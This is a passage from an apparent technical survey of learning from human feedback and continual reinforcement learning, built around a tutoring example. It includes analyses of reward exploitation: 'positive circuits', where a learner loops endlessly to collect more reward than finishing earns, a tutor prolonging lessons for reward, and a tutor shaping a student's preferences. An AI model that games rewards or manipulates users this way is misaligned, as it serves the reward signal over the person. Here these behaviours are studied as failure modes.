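Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could also explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore had people rate the same action after different histories. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. On the first two walks, a bad dog went straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

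People whose dog had been bad gave the first step of the third walk an average score of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So the same step can receive praise or blame depending on the learner's history, which MacGlashan and colleagues call policy-dependent feedback. The result fits the advantage function less well, because the alright dog did what it always did, so its advantage was 0, yet it received the lowest average score. The people scoring it may have been comparing the step with the shortest route as well as with the dog's past behavior.

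On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. To allow for human reaction time, it credited feedback to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. Eligibility traces extended the credit to actions before that. For feedback of +1 or −1, the trace decayed by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an action one second earlier received about 21% as much credit. For a reward of +4, the factor was 0.9999, so even an action a minute earlier received 83% as much. The trainer used the +4 reward for a whole sequence in which the robot had followed a ball to a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts. A co-author did the training, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users.

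Researchers also disagree about what COACH learns from other kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, show that COACH can settle on a poor policy if people give plain rewards, because it ignores the discount factor and acts as if γ were 1. In their example, the best direction from the starting state changes at γ = 0.6, but COACH chooses the same direction whatever γ is. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges under reward feedback, advantage feedback and "policy feedback", which is 1 if the action matches what the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise.

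The proof allows for endless episodes, but the method would be impractical for a long-term tutor. With γ = 0.99, the update at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so what the student wants from then on has almost no effect on what the tutor learns. For someone working with the same user for a year, acting as if γ were 1 may not be a serious mistake.

Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes for each. TAMER failed when the simulated trainer gave plain rewards, as expected of a myopic learner. Q-learning did well under all three feedback schemes, including advantage feedback, for which it has no guarantee. Advantage feedback changes whenever the policy changes, and the new feedback then changes the policy again. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this process always converges. They also cite behavioural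 evidence that people do not typically give one-step rewards. Interpreting feedback as reward is therefore most convenient for TD learning, but this evidence suggests it is the least accurate description of what people do.

### Praise adds up

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that nearly all researchers who trained systems with human feedback had used unusually low discount factors (γ). With a programmed reward, γ is rarely below 0.9, but most of these systems used values from 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER used 0. Pilarski's prosthetic arm used γ = 0.99 but also discounted steeply, because its steps lasted 5 milliseconds and a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value.

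Their explanation starts from people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the learner was generally at its worst. Of 46 trainers in Knox and Stone's earlier studies of Tetris and a driving task, 45 gave more positive than negative reward. Eight of the Tetris agents the trainers taught could not clear ten lines a game.

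This also fits poorly with the advantage reading. Advantages average to 0 over the learner's own choices, so a trainer who gave pure advantages would be generous only while the learner was improving. COACH can tolerate the extra generosity if it is the same for every action. If a student adds 1 to every rating in N and the tutor answers with probability p, the extra 1 moves θ up by α(1 − p) after an answer and down by αp after an explanation. These changes cancel on average, so the extra 1 adds only noise.

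Generous feedback does much more harm to a learner that adds up rewards in a task with an end. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for each step away from it. A learner one step from the goal can finish, earn 1 and end the episode. Or it can step back and forward forever, earning 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ²). This total exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62, and reaches 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The learner then gets more reward by never reaching the goal, even though the trainer rewarded only the right steps. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. A tutor has the same incentive to prolong a lesson if the student leaves once the problem is solved.

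Their first test used mountain car, a standard problem where a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took 19 reward models that people had trained with TAMER and ran a version of Sarsa(λ) on each for 4,000 episodes at various discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, with the car never reaching the top within the 400-step limit, and 18 did so at γ = 0.99. The learners all collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at what they were trained to do. But the trainers had given their feedback to a myopic learner, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

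A second experiment removed that problem by having people train the same learner that would be used to judge their feedback. Participants recruited online used two keys, worth +1 and −1, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. The robot used VI-TAMER, which learns a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but treats the model's output as a reward and plans ahead with a chosen γ. Training stopped after five successes or 300 steps.

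Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was highly significant. Of the trainers' 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers did try to adapt to γ. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly positive reward, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only punishment seemed to work. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward created a positive circuit. The seven models without a positive circuit came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

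Giving only negative rewards would remove the circuits, but it would also encourage the learner to end the episode, even badly. A learner that loses a point on every step can lose fewer points by crashing the car if that ends the episode sooner.

### Removing the end

Knox and Stone then made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and kept accumulating reward. In the example of the trainer who gives 1 for each step forward, finishing now leads to another round of approved steps. At γ = 0.99, always moving forward earns a total of 100, against 49.7 for going back and forth. A uniformly generous trainer no longer does harm, just as a student who rates everything one point higher leaves the best policy unchanged.

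With this one change, people could train far-sighted learners. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the robot to the water five times within 300 steps, the highest success rate of any condition. The differences between discount factors below 1 were not significant, though, so looking ahead brought no clear gain over γ = 0 on the task itself.

A high γ helped when the starting square or the maze changed. Knox and Stone started the successful robots from each of ten squares that were off the shortest route, some of which the robots might never have visited in training. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 reached the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Robots trained with a high γ seem to have learned something about where the goal was, and not only which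 moves the trainer liked. Or they may simply have seen more of the maze, since γ affected how they moved during training.

For a long-term user, this is the most attractive result in the early literature. A tutor that has learned a student's goal can find a new way to reach it when the old one stops working, without waiting for new ratings on every step. But the experiment changed only the maze while the trainer's goal stayed the same, and a session lasted at most six minutes (450 steps of 0.8 seconds). The task was also continuing only in how the learner counted reward, since the robot still returned to the same square after each success, which amounts to a reset.

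### When the learner can't plan over everything

VI-TAMER is not a TD method. It uses value iteration, which goes through every state and sets its value to the best available sum of predicted reward and discounted next value:

V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)]

This requires the transition probabilities P, which Knox and Stone supplied. With 30 squares and four moves, the program could make about 4,800 updates between the robot's steps, while TD(0) makes one. For a student, no one can supply these probabilities, and there are far too many states to go through.

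Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER to test the effect of less complete planning. It searches forward from the robot's current square, so it updates nearby states much more often than distant ones, as most TD methods do. In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250, and significantly fewer robots completed ten successful trips.

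Knox and Stone suspect that generosity is again the cause. All values start at 0, and mostly positive rewards raise the values of the squares the robot has visited. Familiar squares then look better than unfamiliar ones, so the robot stays near them and the trainer never gets to rate the moves near the water. Starting with high values everywhere would encourage exploration, but the robot would ignore its trainer for a long time, and the trainer might give up. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but did not test this. Reward centering, which subtracts that average, is similar, though Naik and colleagues did not try it on feedback from people.

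The evidence on TD itself comes from the mountain car models. When Knox and Stone repeated that experiment as a continuing task, Sarsa(λ) did better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. In the continuing task, it did best at γ = 0.7, but only 8.4 steps better than at γ = 0, which was not a significant difference. It did especially poorly above 0.9. So making the task continuing helped, but not enough to make a high γ worthwhile for this learner.

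In one variant of the maze, a pit was closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version of this variant, robots with the weaker, locally biased planner were significantly more likely to reach the water ten times than robots with the better planner. A learner that is bad at maximising its objective may be more useful if that objective rewards going in circles.

These experiments support treating a long relationship with a user as a continuing task. They also show that a far-sighted learner can benefit from live human feedback, but not that TD learning can achieve this benefit. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications at the time and far-sighted learning for research.

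### Letting the person look ahead

The weaknesses of the alternative are one argument for myopic approval. Another is that the learner gains nothing by working out where an action leads if the person has already done so. A student with perfect foresight could rate the tutor's actions at their optimal values for γ = 0.9, which are 13.79 for answering in N, 14.21 for explaining and 15.79 for helping in H. A myopic tutor that learned these values would correctly choose to explain.

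A far-sighted tutor could learn the same policy from rewards, and the two kinds of feedback can be converted into each other. For any approval function M, the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

makes M the optimal action values. For explaining, this gives 14.21 − 0.9 × 15.79 = 0, and for answering 13.79 − 0.9 × 14.21 = 1, which are the original rewards. But the conversion takes apart a judgement that the person has already made, and the learner then needs thousands of steps of bootstrapping to put it back together. Supervised learning of M has a fixed target and much better-developed tools.

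Mistakes in feedback also tend to spread less under myopic training. If a student wrongly approves of an answer, a myopic tutor gives it too often in that situation, whereas a far-sighted tutor has a reason to steer from everywhere else towards any state where the student gives too much reward. As positive circuits show, the excess can be small. Some researchers favour myopic training for a separate reason, as a guard against manipulation.

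Approval also helps when a user's wishes change. A tutor that has switched to answering can't detect from plain rewards that the deadline has passed, but a student who judges the choice itself will start to rate answers lower. If TAMER's estimates are 1 for answering and 0 for explaining, and each answer now gets −1, the tutor tries explaining again after seven ratings at α = 0.1. Knox and Stone expected trainers to change their standards even in short sessions, so they recommended models that keep updating and give more weight to recent feedback.

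The drawback is that the person has to judge every kind of decision and know what it will lead to, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage. The student need not rate every message, because TAMER's model can generalise from one situation to similar ones. Relying on the trainer's judgement in this way also tends to limit the learner to what the trainer knows. In the blocked maze, none of the myopic robots found a way round, because their trainers had taught them moves and had never needed to rate the detour.

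How serious this is depends on what the student is judging. Students usually know whether they have time for an explanation today. They are much less likely to know whether this explanation, rather than another, will help them solve a different problem in three weeks. If their feedback is read as reward, they don't have to know. They can leave the explanation unrated and express approval three weeks later, but the learner must then connect that approval to the explanation, which is difficult.

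As a compromise, the student could wait until the end of the week, when some of the consequences are visible, and then rate each of the tutor's decisions separately. The learner would still need no critic, and the ratings would be more than guesses. But at 100 exchanges a day, the student would have to review 700 decisions and remember which ones had made a difference.

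## What a learner needs in order to keep learning

A tutoring system that interprets its student's feedback correctly in September can misinterpret it by March because the student has changed. The system has to keep learning for as long as the lessons last, and many methods that work well for training a system once are poorly suited to continual learning.

### When the best learner never stops

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call an RL problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. Their definition starts with a set of agents called a basis, Λ_B. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is one member. A learning rule uses the whole history so far to pick which member acts next. An agent "reaches" the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like one fixed member forever. If Λ is the set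 of agents available to the designer, the problem is continual when none of the best-performing agents in Λ ever reaches Λ_B.

The answer-or-explain problem fails this test. Let the basis contain two policies for state N, always answering and always explaining. The best tutor explains until the deadline at step 1,000 and answers from then on, so it stops learning at that point. Under average reward, the first 1,000 steps don't count, so a tutor that answers from the start is equally good.

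The problem becomes continual if free and busy periods of 1,000 steps alternate forever. Explaining then earns 1.5 per step in free periods and 0.5 in busy ones, so a tutor that settles on either fixed policy averages 1. A tutor that switched at the right moments would average 1.25.

If the basis also includes a third policy, one that checks the student's calendar and then explains or answers accordingly, the tutor can settle on that policy and the problem no longer requires continual learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a trivial case, some change of basis always has this effect. They argue that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because memory, computation and the network's design limit which policies a learner can represent.

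Their experiment used ten small grid worlds, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching worlds at each step. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

The definition sets no minimum speed of learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that any deployed system that cannot reach an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward faces a continual RL problem. They concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, but object that people usually decide when it happens and what it changes, so performance declines between retrainings. A tutor whose developer retrains it once a year therefore counts as continual, although it may be useless to a student with monthly deadlines.

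### A world too big to learn once

Continual learning can help even when the world does not change. The big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024) is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy or value function even with infinite data, according to the research institute Amii's (2023) summary of an earlier talk by Javed. Sutton argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that any one agent's approximations must be severe because the world contains many other agents. The agent's best option is an approximation that fits the part of the world it is in now, so it has to relearn when it moves to another part.

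The alternating student is a small example. The schedule never changes, so the world is stationary in the technical sense. But a tutor that stores values only for N and H cannot record which kind of period it is in, so it does better by adjusting those values to the current period than by converging on the average of both.

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed the same effect in a simple prediction problem and in computer Go, where the rules are fixed. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that a small agent has to choose what to take in, keep and throw away.

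Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, building a formal setting in which an agent of any size is suboptimal if it stops learning. The agent is a program running inside the environment, so the environment is always larger. However, the agent's objective, "interactivity", measures its ability to keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. An agent that stops learning therefore scores badly almost by construction, which doesn't imply that a student would be dissatisfied with that agent.

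When the hypothesis is applied to a language model and one user, capacity is probably not the limit, because a model with billions of weights has room for far more facts about a student than the student will ever reveal. The tutor instead lacks information, since it sees messages and ratings but not the student's timetable, sleep or exam results. These hidden circumstances also make tracking worthwhile, though a tutor could learn about some of them by asking.

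A continual learner must follow what has changed (tracking), remember what is still true (retention), stay able to learn new things (plasticity) and keep trying actions that currently look inferior (exploration). Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, a large step size helps tracking but overwrites old knowledge faster.

### How fast to follow

Suppose the tutor estimates a single quantity θ, such as how much the student values worked examples. At each step θ moves by a random amount ω with mean 0 and variance q, and the student gives a rating equal to θ plus noise ε with variance σ². The tutor updates its estimate x with a constant step size:

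x ← x + α(rating − x)

Its error e = x − θ then follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)eₜ + αεₜ − ωₜ

If the noise and the drift are independent, the mean squared error P stops changing when P = (1 − α)²P + α²σ² + q. Solving for P gives

P = (ασ² + q/α)/(2 − α) ≈ ασ²/2 + q/(2α)

where the approximation holds for small α. The noise term grows with α because a larger step lets each unreliable rating move the estimate further. The lag term shrinks with α because the estimate catches up sooner. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at α = √q/σ. For σ = 1 and q = 0.0001, that is 0.01.

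| Step size α | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |

A step size ten times too large or too small makes the error about five times as large. A plain average of all past ratings, which is equivalent to a step size of 1/t, gets worse over time because its lag error grows as about qt/3, reaching 0.33 after 10,000 steps.

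Small step sizes do better on a random walk than on steady change, because the walk's steps partly cancel. A student who improves steadily moves in one direction. If θ rises by 0.01 at every step, which matches the typical size of the random steps above, the estimate trails it by 0.01/α. At α = 0.01, the estimate is one unit behind, and the squared error is 1 instead of 0.01.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a bound that covers any pattern of movement. If the estimate starts out correct and the tutor observes θ directly, the total squared error over T steps is at most

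ασ²T/(2 − α) + W/α²

where W is the sum of the squared movements of θ. The step size that balances the two terms is now about the cube root of 2W/(σ²T), or 0.058 in the example. With that value, the error for the steadily improving student is about 0.06. Khodadadian also shows that, in a simple Gaussian model and over a wide range of W, no estimator can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it sees future ratings.

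Persistent errors in the ratings require a smaller step size. If a bad mood lasts and the errors in consecutive ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the noise term in Khodadadian's bound becomes 19 times as large and the best step size falls by a factor of about 2.7. The tutor then has to react more slowly to a moody student, even though a mood and a real change of mind look the same at first.

Khodadadian also applies the bound to TD learning, but only for a small table of values and with a simulator that supplies a fresh transition from every state in each round, and nobody has such a simulator for a student.

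### Learning the step size

The tutor doesn't know σ or q, and both differ between the things it has to learn. How much the student likes jokes may hardly change in a year, whereas how much algebra they know may change in a week. Sutton's Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta algorithm (IDBD), from 1992, therefore gives every weight its own step size and learns it from experience. For a linear prediction with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and error δ, the rule is

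βᵢ ← βᵢ + μδxᵢhᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

where hᵢ is a decaying record of recent changes to wᵢ and μ is a small constant. If a weight keeps moving in the same direction, it is lagging behind its target, and its step size grows. If successive changes cancel, it is mostly following noise, and its step size shrinks.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) tested IDBD on a problem in which some weights kept flipping sign while others stayed constant. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and large ones for the flipping weights, and outperformed ordinary gradient descent, RMSProp and Adam. The last two also adjust each weight's step size, but they do it by normalising gradients, which does not directly reduce the prediction error. *MetaOptimize* (2024) notes that IDBD's derivation ignores some effects of changing step sizes and assumes a specific kind of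 quadratic loss, which a deep network does not have.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton presents such step sizes as half of the solution to catastrophic forgetting, because a new example would barely change most weights. Javed says developers could not apply the method to an existing language model and would have to train one from scratch with it. The two run a company built on these ideas, and the solution is still a research plan at the scale of language models.

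### Keeping what is still true

A tutoring model still needs to be able to do algebra after a student stops wanting explanations. Training the model on the new preference can damage that ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because every skill in a neural network shares weights with others and each update is computed only from the latest data.

Evidence from language models suggests that the source of the training data strongly affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. They tested Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. RL caused less forgetting and performed as well or better on the new task. They concluded that this was because RL trains on on-policy data, here the model's own latest responses.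 The penalty that many RL methods include for moving away from the original model did not explain the difference.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by separating RL's use of on-policy data from its use of bad examples. It compared four methods on science questions, using either on-policy or fixed data, each with and without bad examples. Both on-policy methods changed the model less than the fixed-data methods did for the same gain. Forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned model's responses to the new task had shifted from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

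On-policy RL seems to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, but the advantage is not exclusive to RL. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed the model's own earlier responses into supervised training on a sequence of tasks. For one 7-billion-parameter model, plain sequential training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Replay with a 10% budget reduced that drop to 0.65 points. A 1% budget reduced it to 2.29 points, 46% less than with ordinary replay of old training data. Replaying low-scoring responses was worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the responses also appears to matter.

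These studies test whether a model keeps its old skills when it learns a new task. They do not test what happens when a user reverses a preference and the model should drop part of its old behaviour. On-policy learning could be slow to make that change, because it can only reinforce responses that the model still produces. A tutor that uses replay also has to choose which memories to rehearse, because after the deadline a stored algebra solution is still correct but a stored rating of +3 for harder work is out of date.

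### Staying able to learn

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is a separate failure from forgetting. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, and in each one it had to tell apart two kinds of image from the ImageNet collection, such as two species of animal. Each task had 1,200 training images, which the network went through 250 times before moving on. It was tested only on new images of the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score.

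The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder. More of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, the remaining units had become less varied, and the weights had grown. Keeping the weights small reduced the problem, while several standard techniques, including Adam, made it worse in some of the experiments.

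The problem also occurs in RL. A simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO on an unchanging floor improved for about three million steps, then got worse until it failed in every episode. This can happen even when the task is fixed, because the robot's changing policy keeps changing the data it learns from.

Continual backpropagation is meant to keep a network able to learn by replacing a few of its hidden units during ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score for each hidden unit, equal to the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores. Each replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, so it doesn't affect the network's output at first. Because this also gives a new unit a low score, the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set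 number of steps. With a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units has one unit replaced every ten steps.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton describes this as generating and testing. Ordinary training introduces random weights only at the start, and their variety gradually disappears. Continual backpropagation keeps adding random weights, and gradient descent determines which new units are useful. In the image experiment, the method maintained its accuracy over thousands of tasks.

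One student probably could not generate enough updates to make a tutor lose much plasticity. With batches of 100 images, the 2,000 tasks involved about six million updates, whereas a tutor that updates once per exchange, at 100 exchanges a day, makes 36,500 a year. But the tutor starts from a model that has already been trained for a very long time and may have lost some plasticity as a result.

### Trying what looks worse

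In a problem that never changes, a learner can explore less and less as it becomes surer of its estimates. A tutor with an alternating student has to keep exploring, because its ratings in N are +1 in both kinds of period and so it can't use them to tell which kind it is in.

The toy problem gives a rough estimate of how often the tutor should check whether free time has returned. In a busy period, the tutor loses 1 point each time it explains, because it earns 0 and then +1 over two steps in which answering would have earned 2. In a free period, it loses an average of 0.5 points for every step it spends answering. If the tutor tries an explanation every m steps during a busy period of 1,000 steps, it loses 1,000/m points. It then notices the return of free time about m/2 steps late, which loses another m/4 points. The total loss is lowest, at about 32 points, when m is about 63.

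This assumes that one rating per check is enough. If ratings are noisy, the tutor would need several explanations per check, and a student under pressure might not tolerate them. It would often be easier to ask the student, "Do you have time for the longer version?"

### Values that outlive their reward

Value functions, which are central to the case for TD learning, have a particular weakness when a user's wishes change, because their predictions are still based on the old reward.

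In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced much of modern RLHF, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) kept refitting their reward model as people compared more video clips of the system's behaviour. Because this changed the reward, they wanted RL methods that were robust to such changes, and chose policy gradients. They did not explain what would go wrong with value-based methods, but the tutor provides a simple illustration.

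Suppose a tutor uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, always takes the action with the highest value, and starts from the correct free-period values (again 13.79 for answering in N, 14.21 for explaining and 15.79 for helping in H). When the deadline arrives, the first reward of +1 in H lowers the value of helping by only 0.2, to 15.59. The value of explaining doesn't change until the next explanation, and then it falls by less than 0.02. The tutor gives nine unwanted explanations before it first answers, or about 90 if α = 0.01. It then goes back and forth between answering and explaining until the values of both have fallen much further.

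Removing the critic doesn't remove the old reward from the system, because the policy stores it too. In N, the average policy-gradient update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of explaining. This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the policy changes about 25 times more slowly once the tutor almost always explains, with or without a value function. Christiano and colleagues raised the bonus for random behaviour in their robot experiments for a related reason. The algorithm they used for Atari games, advantage actor-critic, also has a learned critic, so their choice is a stronger argument against letting outdated values pick the actions than against having values at all.

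Value learning can also work in a changing commercial setting. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders since 2021 using value estimates that it updates from live outcomes. Lyft does this even though each match changes where drivers are and so affects later matches. The company reported more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. But it makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, so its estimates can adjust to a change far sooner than those of a tutor with one student.

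### Storing dynamics apart from preferences

After the deadline, explanations still lead to harder work. Only the worth of that work to the student has changed. Successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), take advantage of this by describing each step with a list of features φ and writing the reward as a weighted sum:

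r = φ · w

The weights w represent the user's preferences. The learner then predicts discounted future features instead of discounted future rewards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …]

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

TD learning works for ψ just as it does for values, with the features in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)]

A separate and possibly much faster update fits the preferences to the ratings:

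w ← w + β(r − φ · w)φ

For the tutor, let the two features count answers in N and help in H, so that w is (1, 3) before the deadline and (1, 1) after it. For a tutor that goes on to explain, ψ is (1, 4.26) for answering now and (0, 4.74) for explaining now. With the old preferences, the values are 13.79 and 14.21, as before. With the new ones, they are 5.26 and 4.74, so answering immediately becomes the better choice. The tutor switches once its estimate of the second weight falls below 2.11, which takes six ratings in H at β = 0.1 and only one at β = 0.5. The saving over Q-learning's nine is small here because H is one step from N. If the harder work came 50 steps after the explanation, TD(0) would have to propagate the lower value back through 50 states, whereas a change in w updates the values of all of them at once.

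The new values are still wrong because ψ describes a tutor that goes back to explaining, while always answering is worth 10. Barreto and colleagues address this by storing a separate ψ for each of several past policies and taking the action with the highest value under any of them. A tutor that had kept its ψ from an earlier busy period would find (10, 0) for always answering, which gives the correct value of 10.

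Successor features fail if the student starts to care about something that φ leaves out. For example, if the student comes to want short replies and no feature measures length, no choice of w can express that preference. Successor features also fail if the dynamics change, for example if a tired student no longer goes on to harder work after an explanation, because ψ is then out of date. They don't help a tutor that has stopped visiting H either, since the tutor gets no new evidence about the second weight. Successor features also assume that the learner can estimate preferences as they drift, which is a separate problem.

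### Permanent and transient values

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary values but divide them into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

The transient part Q_T learns quickly, from the TD error of the sum:

Q_T(s, a) ← Q_T(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The permanent part Q_P learns slowly. At intervals it moves a small fraction ᾱ towards the current sum, after which the transient part shrinks by a factor λ or returns to 0:

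Q_P(s, a) ← Q_P(s, a) + ᾱ[Q(s, a) − Q_P(s, a)]

Q_T(s, a) ← λQ_T(s, a)

Over many changes, the permanent part approaches the average of the values that were correct at different times. The transient part only has to learn how the currently correct values differ from that average. In tests on grid worlds and simple video games, the two parts together adapted better than standard value-learning methods.

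For a student who is free half the time, the permanent values are 11.89 for answering in N, 11.61 for explaining and 12.89 for helping in H. Suppose the transient values return to 0 just as a busy period ends. The tutor answers at first, but the +1 ratings are too low to sustain a value of 11.89, so the value of answering falls. After 17 answers at α = 0.1, it drops below the value of explaining, and the tutor tries an explanation. If the student rates the harder work +3, the value of explaining rises and the tutor keeps explaining. The tutor explores in this way because its permanent values retain what it learned when the student was free. An ordinary Q-learner whose value for explaining had fallen below 10 during the busy period would have kept answering forever.

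That depends on how common the better times were. If the student is busy more than about 81% of the time, the permanent value of explaining falls below 10 while the value of answering never does, so a tutor that always takes the highest value never tries explaining again. The method also relies on resetting or shrinking the transient part at about the right rate. If this happens too often, the tutor keeps forgetting that the student is busy, and if it happens too rarely, the transient values become outdated. If the student wants something they have never wanted before, the average in the permanent part is no help and pulls the tutor back towards what the student used to want.

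## Why a user's feedback changes

Every method described so far lowers the value of something when ratings fall. This is a mistake if the student still wants the same things and only the ratings have changed. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) criticizes most models of human feedback in RL for staying fixed throughout an interaction, even though people's knowledge, energy, motivation and circumstances change.

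Feedback is non-stationary if its relation to the learner's behaviour changes over time. Preference drift, a change in what the user wants, is only one possible cause. Some other causes call for recalibration, which means changing how the learner converts ratings into rewards without changing its policy, and some call for no change.

| Cause | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | The student now only wants to pass, and no longer cares why a method works | Change the policy |
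| Hidden change of context | A deadline that the tutor can't see | Change the policy until the context changes back |
| Changed use of the scale | The student used to approve anything acceptable and now approves only excellent help | Recalibrate |
| Fatigue with rating | The student presses buttons without reading | Recalibrate, by giving the ratings less weight |
| Novelty wearing off | Explanations were fun in the first week | Discount the early ratings, and change the policy if the later ones favour something else |
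| Silence | A satisfied student stops rating | Neither |
| Learning what the system can do | The student finds out that the tutor can handle hard problems and brings more of them | Neither, if approval of each kind of problem is unchanged |
| Policy-dependent feedback | Good explanations have become normal, so they no longer earn praise | Neither for a learner like COACH, which expects this; otherwise recalibrate |
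| Preference influence | The tutor's ready-made answers have made the student impatient | Disputed, because following the new preference may reward the tutor for causing it |

Whether a change in feedback counts as drift or context depends partly on what the tutor can observe. A student who wants short replies before every deadline and longer ones at other times has one stable preference that covers both situations. A tutor that treats the change at each deadline as drift discards what it learned about the student's preferences between deadlines and has to learn it again.

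Recalibrating with reward centering corrects for a student who has become stricter about everything, but it would also hide the complaints of a student who has become unhappy with everything the tutor does.

There is evidence that interacting with an AI can change a user's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

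### Cobot

An early experiment with real users ran into several of these causes at once. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) describes a program of the same name that people trained from May to October 2000 in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat and act by typing. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start either of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which people join in if they agree with a phrase), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users could reward or punish it with a command, and it also counted some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker feedback.

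Cobot learned by a policy-gradient method that credited feedback to the latest action and, in part, to earlier ones. It kept a separate value function and policy for each user. The inputs included how active that user was and how many of their friends were present, and each input had a learned weight for every action. When several users were in the room, Cobot acted on a mixture of their policies. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly to keep each learning problem small and partly to stop the most active trainers from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else.

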